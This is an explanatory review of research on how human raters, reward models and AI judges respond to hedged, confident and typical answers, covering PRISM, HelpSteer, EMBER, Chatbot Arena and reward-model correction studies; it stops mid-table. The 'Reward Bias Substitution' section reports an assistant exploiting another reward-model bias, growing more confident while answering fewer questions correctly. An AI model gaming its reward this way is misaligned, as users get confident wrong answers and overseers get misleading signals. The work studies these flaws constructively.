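If raters choose one kind of answer 53 times out of 100, most of them may weakly prefer it, a few may strongly prefer it, or careless ratings may be hiding a strong preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels don't record a settled preference at all. In the PRISM dataset, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had scored on a 100-point scale. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of those pairs (20%). On three occasions, one annotator saw an assistant answer "Hello" with an offer of help, and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100.

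Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which identical text received inconsistent scores. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, in which the person probably had no preference to report, and 14 as preferences made up on the spot from whatever stood out. Only one looked like a real but unsettled opinion. These categories rest on the researchers' reading of the cases, and the data are scores, not choices between two answers. The researchers also accept that raters probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

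Labels are probably among the less stable ones when two accurate answers differ only in a hedge. Purely random choices would make a penalty on hedges look smaller, but they wouldn't create one. Hedged texts won about 47% of the comparisons in Zhou and colleagues' datasets. If half of those choices were random, hedged texts would have won about 44% of the rest.

More troublingly, raters with no view of their own may judge by the wording. In a second dataset, one annotator gave the maximum harm score to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to an equivalent request worded differently. Among equivalent pairs of prompts, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. If rephrasing a request can change its harm rating that much, a hedge could easily decide which answer a rater chooses when two seem equally good. The reward model would then be trained on a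 reaction to tone as if it were a judgement of the whole answer.

Ghafouri and colleagues also cite older experiments in which people chose one option but gave a higher score to the one they rejected. Results from rating scales therefore don't necessarily apply to comparisons, which matters for the next experiment because its participants scored every answer.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

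In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied the tone of AI answers with hidden instructions telling language models to respond either "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". They also collected answers without such an instruction. One group of crowd workers scored the quality of each answer from 1 to 5. Another group marked errors and was told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

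| Instruction to the model | Answers the crowd marked as factually wrong | Answers the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, but crowd workers found the fewest in them. The workers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate in assertive ones. They were supposed to look facts up, so either they often didn't or the tone swayed them anyway. In a separate part of the study, factual errors had only a limited effect on quality scores, lowering them far less than refusals to answer did.

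The quality scores resemble the pattern in the preference datasets. Hosking and colleagues report averages of 3.84 for assertive answers, 3.75 for answers without a special instruction and 2.95 for cautious ones. Compared with answers without a special instruction, assertive answers scored 0.09 points higher and cautious ones 0.80 lower.

But the instruction to be cautious changed more than the tone, raising refusals from 3.5% to 24% of answers. The researchers left refusals out of the error rates in the table, but the remaining answers still differed in content. Asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about that but could explain how to make regular gin. A rater who marks that down is objecting to a useless answer. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong, which may be why the researchers found fewer errors in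 them. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that assertiveness makes errors harder to notice than that raters dislike hedging itself.

Assertiveness and quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 across all the answers. Hosking and colleagues point out that the causation could run either way, since people may also perceive good answers as more assertive.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

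More recent experiments come closer to isolating the hedge, though most of them measure belief or trust, not preference. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 participants read exchanges from a puzzle game in which a Worker places pieces on a Helper's instructions. They then judged whether the Worker had placed a piece correctly. In the puzzles used, the Worker got only 36% of the pieces right. The researchers gave different groups different versions of the Worker's message:

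| Version | Perceived correctness (0–100) | Apparent confidence (0–100) | Gap between ratings of right and wrong placements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 77.6 | 85.5 | −0.1 |
| With a description | 67.3 | 85.7 | 16.8 |
| Hedged | 56.1 | 58.5 | 27.7 |
| With the board visible | 53.7 | 83.3 | 26.6 |

Participants who read generic messages believed them far too often and couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones. Hedged messages led participants to give lower ratings, which was correct because the Worker was usually wrong. They also helped participants tell right placements from wrong ones about as well as seeing the board did. Lower ratings for hedged messages are therefore evidence of bias only if the messages deserved higher ones.

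Sounding unsure wasn't enough to produce this benefit. In a smaller exploratory "self-hedged" condition, the Worker's apparent confidence was about as low, at 56.6, but the gap between right and wrong placements was only 8.8 points. Adding a description helped without reducing apparent confidence, presumably because it gave people something to check.

Showing uncertainty doesn't necessarily reduce trust. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) displayed the uncertainty of an AI's answers in several ways and asked people how confident they were in those answers. The group that saw no uncertainty display was the least confident, averaging 3.24 out of 5. The average over all groups was 3.41, so the difference is slight, and it comes from an exploratory analysis. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites two other experiments, by Kim and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues,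 in which reliable expressions of uncertainty could increase trust and satisfaction.

Uncertainty seems to fare better in these results than in the preference datasets, and the form it takes may be one reason. Experiments on AI text often use the kind of hedge that did worst in the sports studies. For example, the hedged answers in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) contained phrases such as "I'm not sure" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer". The researchers found that the language model's default answers contained no words such as "might" or "possibly", so they used those answers as the neutral version. If plain statements are the norm, a hedge is more noticeable.

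An experiment could settle the question for one-shot ratings by showing people two answers that make the same claim, one plainly and one with a stated probability, and asking which they prefer. It would include both facts and forecasts.

### Judges who know the answer

If tone matters because raters can't check the answers, it should stop mattering when they can. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this with a benchmark called EMBER. It presents AI answers to factual questions in three versions that make the same claim, one plain, one with a certainty marker and one with a hedge. Nine people judged whether answers were correct by comparing them with a reference answer, with a different three judging 100 answers of each version.

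The human raters' verdicts were accurate 87.3% of the time for answers that expressed certainty, 87.3% for plain ones and 87.0% for hedged ones. Each group had 300 verdicts, so the 0.3-point difference is a single verdict. Most of the AI judges the researchers tested, by contrast, were more likely to mark an answer wrong when it contained a hedge.

The test is too small to rule out an effect of a few percentage points. Judges who are too harsh on hedged answers will also wrongly reject some correct ones but catch more wrong ones, so the bias might not show up in their accuracy. But about 85% of the answers in the benchmark as a whole are correct, so the two effects wouldn't cancel out. If judges had rejected an extra 10% of both the right and the wrong hedged answers, their accuracy would have fallen by about 7 points.

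The judges also had an easier task than ordinary raters, since they only marked answers correct or incorrect. Someone comparing two answers may legitimately care about how pleasant or useful each one is. Even a rater with an answer key might prefer a correct answer without the hedge because it is quicker to read. The result supports only the narrower conclusion that a hedge needn't distort judgements of truth when the rater has the correct answer.

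### Are raters simply being rational?

Perhaps raters who mark down hedges are making a sensible guess, as the error rates that Sadi and colleagues found would suggest. Zhou and colleagues asked nine language models four-option exam questions, mostly with prompts that encouraged them to state how sure they were. Answers with certainty markers were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%, where guessing would give 25%. By the same calculation as before, if a rater compares one answer of each kind and exactly one is right, the chance that it is the certain one is

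(0.53 × 0.68) / (0.53 × 0.68 + 0.47 × 0.32) ≈ 0.71

A rater who can judge only by tone should therefore pick the certain answer every time. In the preference datasets, hedged texts lost to certain ones only slightly more often than they won, so by this standard the penalty on hedges is, if anything, too small. This objection is good, and it means that neither the dataset counts nor the low ratings of "not sure" advisers prove that people are irrational.

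Confident answers are not always more accurate, however. The 53% and 32% come from models that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2023, while the texts in the preference datasets came from other systems answering other kinds of prompts. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, the assertive answers were wrong about twice as often as the cautious ones, and the crowd still trusted the assertive ones more. Trusting confident answers may work on average, but it will fail whenever someone can change the tone without improving the content, as the researchers did with a one-sentence instruction.

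Training can change the tone in the same way. Hedges are informative in Zhou and colleagues' data because the models hedged more often when they were wrong. Across the prompts, about 20% of the answers contained certainty markers and 14% contained hedges. If training made all the hedged answers certain without changing their claims, the certain answers would be right about 44% of the time instead of 53%, and raters would lose the cue that made their guess sensible.

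## Do raters prefer unusual answers or familiar ones?

Raters could reward a confident tone and still dislike unusual claims, so whether they prefer familiar claims needs separate evidence. Most of the relevant studies measure typicality, or how predictable a text's wording is to a language model, and they find that people tend to prefer familiar text. But typical wording can express an unusual claim. If most economists expect a bank to hold its rate, "The bank will cut its rate" is an outlier forecast, even though its wording is as ordinary as "The bank will hold its rate". A consensus forecast can also be worded unusually.

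### The taste for familiar wording

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in a text, given the tokens before it. The average of the logarithms of these probabilities serves as a typicality score, which is higher for more predictable text. Many studies instead report perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the people who label training data systematically favour typical text, and call this typicality bias. They cite psychological research suggesting that people come to like what they see often and take easily read text to be truer. To test the idea, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored individual answers for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, then fitted a Bradley-Terry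 model with this reward:

reward = usefulness + α × typicality

The weight α is zero if raters don't care how familiar a text is and positive if they favour familiar text. The estimate was 0.57 using typicality scores from the model Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using scores from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival therefore had about a 59% chance of getting the higher helpfulness score, where 50% means no preference.

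However, two equally correct answers can differ in quality. The more typical one may also be longer or more coherent, and the regression doesn't control for either. Raters also scored each answer separately rather than choosing between the two, and their scores might not match the choices they would have made.

Zhang and colleagues also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and found that the preferred text was the more typical one in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs. But they did not control for correctness in these samples, and GPT-4 labelled one of the datasets.

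People's ratings of fiction also favor the familiar, but more weakly. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected human ratings of 200 short stories, half by people and half by AI, on creativity and ten related qualities. Stories with higher perplexity, meaning less predictable text, got slightly lower ratings on almost all of these qualities. The strongest correlation was −0.23, for effectiveness.

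### How a mild bias narrows an assistant

Zhang and colleagues put the typicality term into the training formula given earlier, which multiplies an answer's starting probability by exp(reward / β). If typicality is the logarithm of the starting probability, the bias contributes a factor of

exp((α / β) × log(starting probability)) = (starting probability)^(α/β)

and the whole formula becomes

new probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(usefulness / β)

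where ∝ means "proportional to". If the candidate answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them and drops out. Training then raises each starting probability to a power greater than 1 and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a model starts out telling three equally good jokes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α is twice β, the power is 3. The cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their sum, 0.16, gives new probabilities of about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The model now tells the first joke nearly four times out of five, although raters find it no funnier than the others.

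It is tempting to put the measured weight of 0.57 straight into this formula. With β at 0.1, the power would be 6.7. But the appendix to *Verbalized Sampling* shows that the two steps use different measures of typicality. Zhang and colleagues fitted the weight to the average log-likelihood per token, while their derivation uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer. That is a sum over its tokens, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) set out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. For answers of equal length L, the average is the sum divided by L, so the power should be

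1 + α / (βL)

For jokes of 20 tokens, that is about 1.3.

| | First joke | Second joke | Third joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Power 3 (α twice β) | 78% | 17% | 5% |
| Power 6.7 (per-token weight used directly) | 97% | 3% | Under 1% |
| Power 1.3 (corrected for 20 tokens) | 55% | 28% | 17% |

If the answers differ in length, no single power describes the change. The derivation also assumes that training starts from the same model used to measure typicality, but developers usually start from a model that has already been trained on example answers.

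Even with the correction, the bias can have a large effect. It has little effect on these three jokes because they are almost equally typical per token, but whole styles of joke can differ much more. Suppose a model starts out telling formulaic and inventive jokes equally often, and the formulaic ones are one standard deviation more typical. A 59% preference for the formulaic ones means odds of about 1.42 to 1. With β at 0.1, training raises those odds to the tenth power, so formulaic jokes then outnumber inventive ones by about 33 to 1.

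### Other reasons for sameness

An assistant can become repetitive even if its raters didn't prefer familiar text. Xiao and colleagues give the example of two answers that split raters 51% to 49%. If developers train the assistant purely to maximize reward, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model, it will always give the answer that 51% prefer. This happens even when the reward model captures people's preferences perfectly and typicality plays no part in them.

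Much of the narrowing can also happen before training on preferences begins. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed versions of the open model Olmo 3 through training and measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. The "Think" version lost 62% of the original diversity while learning to imitate example answers, and only another 4% when it trained on preferences. For the "Instruct" version, the losses were 38% and 23%. The 23% doesn't reflect human taste alone, because GPT models judged some of the preference pairs.

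Narrowing isn't inevitable either. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) compared four models with people in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. On survey questions, three of the four gave less varied answers than human respondents, but on programming problems some models produced more varied solutions than human programmers. Further training on human responses brought the models' variety closer to human levels, whether it had been lower or higher.

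### AI judges and predictable text

AI judges seem to favour predictable text more than people do. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) used data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The study grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model, and had several models judge them. Most of these judges favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than the human voters had. For most judges, having written the answer themselves made little difference, so a judge's apparent preference for its own work may largely be a preference for text it finds predictable.

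Newer results support a weaker version of that explanation. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges gave tokens a typical probability of about 50% in text from their own model family and 25% in other text. Adjusting for predictability shrank the judges' extra support for their own family by 61%. The cause is still unsettled because good text may also be easier to predict. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found self-preference even among the outputs that were most predictable to each judge, clearly on coding tasks and barely on health questions. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages. The correlation between perplexity and a judge's preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, and a bias between languages remained when the difference in perplexity was the same.

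The gap between human raters and AI judges is clearest in fiction. In Tutone and colleagues' study, human raters scored the human and AI stories about equally for creativity, at 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. The AI judge gave every AI story a perfect 5 for creativity and originality. It also tended to give higher novelty scores to stories that were more predictable to it, though "novel" usually means less predictable.

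Training is an obvious possible cause, since a model that learns to write what raters like might also learn to reward it. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* by following two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from their base models, which had only learned to predict text, through later training. Each version wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family. The stories became more predictable after the later training. Measured by a model from the other family, they were 7% to 9% less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% less for Zephyr.

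When the models judged which of two stories was better, their estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by less than a percentage point in every trained version. For the pairs that differed most in predictability, the upper bound on that growth was about 5 points.

This result fits the others better than it seems to. OLMo-2's base model already slightly favoured predictable stories, so judges may favour predictability before any training on preferences. The models tested from both families were small, at 7 billion parameters. Each pair compared stories from two training stages, so the experiment can't separate a preference for predictability from a preference for the later model's writing.

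Sometimes the predictable text is better. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to make less predictable stories by increasing the randomness of the writer's word choices. One resulting story contradicted itself about whether a river still existed. The two researchers read eight pairs of stories, some made this way and some picked from ordinary output, without knowing which story was which. They preferred the more predictable story in six of the pairs. Raters who prefer predictable text may be objecting to incoherence, which could also partly explain the HelpSteer result.

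### Unusual claims in ordinary words

An unusual claim may hardly affect an answer's typicality. Suppose a language model gives "hold" four times the probability of "cut" after "The bank will". In a seven-token sentence, that one word raises the average log-likelihood of the "hold" version by about 0.2. Under Zhang and colleagues' weight of 0.57, "hold" would win about 53% of comparisons. In a 100-token answer, it would win only 50.2%. The rest of the answer may not favor "hold" either, because the usual reasons for a cut are easy to predict once the answer has predicted one.

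Wording can also become more varied while content becomes less so. When Karouzos and colleagues gave story prompts to Olmo 3 models, the trained Think model scored higher than the base model on variety of vocabulary (0.80 versus 0.23) but lower on variety of meaning (0.20 versus 0.54). Someone who measured only vocabulary would have concluded that training made the stories more diverse.

Evidence about claims themselves comes mainly from research on sycophancy, assistants' tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. In the comparisons Bai and colleagues collected, the user and the rater were the same person, so the user's views were also the rater's. Sharma and colleagues also found that people sometimes preferred a convincingly written answer that agreed with a user's mistake over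 a correct one.

If most raters share the consensus view, the consensus answer benefits when raters prefer answers they agree with. Suppose 80% of raters expect the central bank to hold its rate, and each rater picks the answer that matches their own view 60% of the time. "Hold" then wins 56% of comparisons. With β at 0.1, training would move an assistant from predicting a hold half the time to predicting one 92% of the time. This happens even though no rater in the example dislikes answers for being unusual, and those who expect a cut prefer the outlier.

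A preference for familiar answers can favour an outlier when raters are misinformed. Many people believe they must wait 24 hours before reporting someone missing, although police advise doing so immediately. An answer that recommends waiting is an outlier among informed sources, but it will sound familiar to a rater who shares the misconception. Whether this preference pushes an assistant towards the consensus therefore depends on who the raters are.

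Raters also appear to reward content that the other answer lacks. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons of AI answers to scientific questions, judged by 102 researchers. A one-standard-deviation increase in an answer's distinct content, relative to its rival, was associated with a 4.2-point higher chance of winning, after adjustment for length and citations. The four AI judges they tested favoured distinct content much more strongly than the researchers did.

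This result counts against the simple idea that raters prefer the usual answer. But one answer can contain something the other lacks because it covers more of the question, and both answers in each pair drew on the same retrieved documents. Hou and colleagues measured how much the two answers overlapped, not whether either disagreed with the field. A direct test would have to vary the claim, keep the wording, length and tone the same, and record what each rater believed beforehand.

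### When people want something new

Raters are most likely to prefer unusual answers when judging jokes and stories. In Tutone and colleagues' study, people who rated a story as more creative also tended to rate it as more novel, original and surprising. Yet they didn't give higher ratings to stories with less predictable wording. These findings are compatible, since a surprising plot can be told in ordinary sentences.

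Single comparisons are badly suited to rewarding variety, even when people want it. Zhang and colleagues asked an assistant for a joke about cars five times, and each time it told the same pun about a fork in the road. A rater who sees the pun once can't know that the assistant keeps repeating it. When the researchers instead asked for several jokes with their probabilities, they got five different ones. Across their creative writing tasks, this method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, so training had not erased the less typical answers.

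AI judges asked to reward creativity can favor unusual text too strongly. Nik Khah and Bahreini showed their judges real stories alongside copies with the words in random order. Every version chose the real story at least 88% of the time when asked which was better, but one version of Zephyr chose the scrambled words 87% of the time when asked which was more creative. That version does seem to favor unusual text, but training on its verdicts would reward nonsense.

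### What Llama 4's arena votes rewarded

In April 2025 a model with a distinctive style did well in public voting. Meta announced that an "experimental chat version" of its Llama 4 Maverick model had scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users soon noticed that the public release lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers of the arena version. When the site added the public release, it came 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena, which runs the site, complained that Meta should have made clear that the experimental model was customized "to optimize for human preference".

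The experimental model's high ranking seems to reflect ordinary tastes more than a reward for standing out. When LMArena adjusted its rankings statistically for the length and formatting of answers, the model dropped from second to fifth, as The Decoder reported in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues also adjusted for emotional tone and emojis, and the model was again among those that fell in rank.

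Length mattered most in their regression, with a coefficient of 0.238. A very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029 and a neutral one −0.026, and in direct comparisons very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The coefficient for emojis was −0.004, so emojis probably did little to help the experimental model, though they were the most conspicuous feature of its answers. These figures are observational, and longer or more cheerful answers may also have been better in other ways. Still, the figures fit with *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), which found that the arena voters' tastes differed mainly over features of style such as verbosity, tone and formatting.

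None of these variables measures how unusual an answer's claims or wording were, so the votes don't rule out some preference for distinctive answers. The Llama 4 case is good evidence that a developer can win one-shot ratings through style, but a long, cheerful answer can repeat the common view throughout, so the case provides almost no evidence that raters prefer outlier claims.

Luck may also have contributed to the high score. *Alibaba outdoes itself with latest open models* summarizes a study alleging that Meta privately tested 27 variants before the Llama 4 release and published only the best one's score. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of the study's claims and argues that any advantage from such selection disappears quickly as new votes arrive. If the 27 variants were equally good, random variation would put the highest score about two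 standard errors above their true level until new votes lowered it.

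## Confidence bias in reward models and AI judges

Human raters judge only a small part of what an assistant writes during training, and the reward model scores the rest. Developers also use AI judges to label comparisons and to grade finished assistants. *Jagged Judges* (2026) notes that most AI judges give a single verdict and are probably never challenged on it, so they too give one-shot ratings.

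An automatic grader repeats its bias more consistently than a crowd does because it judges every answer in the same way, so asking it several times hardly helps. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors in repeated votes from the same Qwen3 judge, where 1 would mean that every vote was wrong on the same questions. A grader that copied only people's mild dislike of hedging would therefore apply it very consistently, while one that exaggerated that dislike, or had a bias people don't share, would train the assistant towards something its raters never asked for.

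### Early probes of reward models

Zhou and colleagues tested an open reward model from OpenAssistant that was trained on the four preference datasets described earlier. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening words of a reply. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings with a certainty marker 0.82, and hedged openings −1.86.

If one answer had the average reward score for plain texts and another had the average for hedged texts, the Bradley-Terry formula would give the plain one a 99.7% chance of winning. In the human comparisons, plain texts beat hedged ones by only 9 percentage points, so at face value the reward model greatly exaggerated the human preference.

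But an opening such as "I think it's" contains no answer, so the scores may not carry over to complete replies. Fein and colleagues later tested the same reward model on complete answers. When given two versions of a wrong answer, it scored the direct one higher about 66% of the time. That is a stronger preference than the human comparisons showed, but far below 99.7%.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested stated confidence in numbers. They started from RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. To the prompts they added an instruction to rate one's confidence from 0 to 10, and to the answers a line such as "Confidence: 2". Low scores ran from 0 to 3 and high scores from 7 to 10. They then compared four arrangements:

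- the original answers, with no scores
- the better answer with a low score against the worse answer with a high one
- the better answer against itself, once with a high score and once with a low one
- the worse answer against itself in the same way

Without scores, the reward models usually picked the better answer. When the worse answer carried the high score, they picked it much more often. In the last two arrangements, they consistently favoured the high score, whether the answer was good or bad. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model. A model trained this way showed the same bias in the preferences implied by its probabilities.

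Favouring a high score on the better answer is reasonable, so the evidence of bias comes from the worse answers. But a worse answer isn't necessarily wrong, so a fairly high score may sometimes be appropriate.

The result also bears on whether graders can develop a preference that their training data didn't show. Leng and colleagues point out that the data used to train reward models rarely contain confidence scores, so the models probably didn't learn to favour high scores from people's reactions to such scores. They may have carried the preference over from other signs of confidence. People might well share it, since Price and Stone's students preferred the adviser who gave more extreme probabilities.

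### Hedged right answers against direct wrong ones

Fein and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and the older OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had also tested. One of the Skywork models led the RewardBench2 leaderboard at the time. The questions came from four benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics. A direct answer read "The answer is" followed by the answer, and a hedged one began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

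All five models departed from the ideal ranking, in which any right answer beats any wrong one and a hedge improves only a wrong answer. When the right answer was hedged, they picked it over a direct wrong answer 22.6 percentage points less often on average. Each model also preferred a direct wrong answer to the same answer with a hedge, on average across the benchmarks. The only exception on an individual benchmark was the Allen Institute's model, which preferred the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA, a set of general knowledge questions.

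Comparing a hedged right answer with a direct wrong one comes close to testing the worry that boldness is rewarded. On questions like these, the right answer is nearly always the consensus answer, so a wrong one is an outlier. Averaged over the models and benchmarks, the hedged right answer won about 44% of the time. It would have won about 66% without the hedge. The reward models therefore favoured the consensus claim when tone was equal, but the hedge was enough to reverse the result.

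Comparisons in which hedging competes with correctness measure the bias better than comparisons between hedged and direct versions of a wrong answer. Their results depend on how much hedging affects the score relative to correctness. Two of the Skywork models scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher only about 5% of the time, but even a tiny penalty for hedging could produce that result. A reward model gives a text the same score every time, so if the hedge is the only difference and always lowers the score by a hundredth of a point, the direct version will win every comparison.

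The 22.6-point loss of accuracy comes from questions on which the reward model would have picked the right answer if both answers had been direct. The model therefore had some information about which claim was right, but the hedge outweighed it, so the loss can't be explained as a sensible guess by a grader that could judge only by tone.

### Removing the hedging direction

Fein and colleagues also found a way to correct the bias without retraining the reward model. It relies on the fact that a language model represents a text internally as a long list of numbers, called its activations. A list of this kind can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a property such as hedging may correspond roughly to one direction in that space. The method has four steps:

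1. Take several hundred questions and write each answer twice, once hedged and once direct. Run both versions through the reward model and record the activations in its final layer at the last token.
2. Average the activations of the hedged versions, average those of the direct versions, and subtract the second average from the first. Because the questions and answers are the same in both sets, most other differences cancel out. Scale the result to length 1 and call it p, the hedging direction.
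3. For any new answer with activations h, multiply h and p entry by entry and add up the products. The sum, p·h, measures how far the answer lies along the hedging direction.
4. Subtract that amount of the direction, and compute the reward from what is left:

h_new = h − α(p·h)p

With α at 1, the new activations have no component along p. The rest of h stays as it was.

A reward model's last step is typically a weighted sum of the activations, r = w·h, so removing the hedging direction p changes the reward by −(p·h)(w·p). Suppose, with invented numbers, that w·p is −2, and that p·h is 0.5 for a direct answer and 2 for its hedged version. The direction then lowers the direct answer's reward by 1 point and the hedged answer's by 4, which puts the hedged answer 3 points behind. Removing the direction eliminates this gap, but any effect of the hedge that lies in other directions remains.

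The correction nearly eliminated the penalty on right answers:

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer has a hedge (points), before | After | Hedged version of a wrong answer preferred, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 | 34% | 46% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 | 5% | 60% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 1.8 | 13% | 64% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 22.6 | 0.5 | 26% | 70% |
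| Skywork Llama 8B | 27.1 | 0.8 | 5% | 60% |

A negative loss means the hedge now helps slightly. The models' average accuracy on RewardBench2, which covers much more than hedging, was 70.1% both before and after.

After the correction, the models' preference for direct answers over hedged ones also depended more on whether they could answer the question. Before it, the Skywork Llama model preferred the direct version of the right answer about 98% of the time on questions it otherwise ranked correctly and 94% of the time on questions it got wrong. Afterwards, the figures were about 65% and 39%. The reward model seems to have contained some information about its own reliability that its bias against hedging had masked.

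A second test shows that the correction can also remove useful information. Fein and colleagues labeled right answers "low", "medium" or "high" confidence and checked whether the models preferred higher confidence on questions they ranked correctly. Before correction, the correlation was 0.35 for the best model and almost zero for the worst. Fully removing the directions for these labels raised it from 0.18 to 0.39 in the larger Skywork Qwen model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in the Skywork Llama model. Removing half as much left the Llama model's correlation unchanged.

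It is hard to know how well the correction would work in practice, for two reasons. Fein and colleagues used the same hedge to find the direction and to run the main test. Their evidence from other wordings is more limited: when the original and corrected models disagreed on RewardBench2, GPT-5.1 rated the corrected model's choices as more uncertain. They also didn't train an assistant with the corrected reward models.

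Training could undo some of the benefit. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that fixing one bias can lead the assistant to exploit another, and that removing such directions carries this risk. They trained a small assistant with the Skywork Llama reward model and a penalty on long answers. Its answers became shorter, but it also stated more confidence and got fewer open trivia questions right. Fixing a bias against hedging might likewise lead an assistant to exploit a bias toward long or flattering answers. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on such fixes, and none reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of substitution. They recommend checking an assistant's answers for several biases at once after training.

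The same experiment shows that a reward model's bias doesn't always carry over to the assistant. Without the length penalty, the assistant's stated confidence stayed at its starting level, even though the reward model penalized hedged right answers by 27 points.

### AI judges with the answer in front of them

An AI judge takes written instructions and gives its verdict in words, so developers can give it an answer key. A key kept tone from affecting the verdicts of the human judges described earlier, and *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* used the EMBER benchmark to test whether it does the same for AI judges. The benchmark's first part contains 2,000 answers to trivia and search questions, written by GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. GPT-4o added hedges and certainty markers from lists of the 20 most common of each that Zhou and colleagues had found in AI answers.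 The judges marked each answer right or wrong against a reference answer.

These are the shares of GPT-4's correct answers that each judge marked as correct:

| Judge | Plain | With certainty marker | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

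Every judge did best with plain answers, slightly worse with answers that expressed certainty, and worst with hedged answers. Zhou and colleagues' reward model had ranked the three types in the same order. The researchers who tested the judges conclude that larger ones are more robust, but GPT-4o lost 19 points when answers were hedged and GPT-3.5-turbo lost only 5.

GPT-4-turbo appears to follow the general pattern, though weakly. Its accuracy on correct answers fell from 91.7% to 88.5% when they were hedged, based on the figures in the table above, which combine the researchers' separate results for the two sets of questions. The researchers describe this judge as an exception that favoured answers with markers, because their main results show a rise from 86.5% to 88.5%, but those results seem to have swapped its figures for correct and incorrect answers.

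The hedges also raised GPT-4o's accuracy in judging GPT-4's incorrect answers from 82.1% to 88.6%. With the hedges, GPT-4o correctly judged about 10 more of the 156 incorrect answers, but about 160 fewer of the 844 correct ones.

The wording of some hedges might explain the AI judges' errors. About a fifth of the hedges were "I cannot provide a definitive answer" or "I cannot say for certain", which a judge could read as a refusal, and "seems unlikely" could cast doubt on the claim. But the human judges, who also had the reference answers, were almost equally accurate on hedged and plain answers.

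### Choosing between two answers

The second part of EMBER is closer to a one-shot rating. The judge sees an instruction and two responses, one correct and one incorrect, and must pick the correct one without an answer key. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because judges can favour whichever response comes first.

| Judge | Both plain | Correct one hedged, incorrect one plain | Correct one hedged, incorrect one certain |
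|---|---|---|---|
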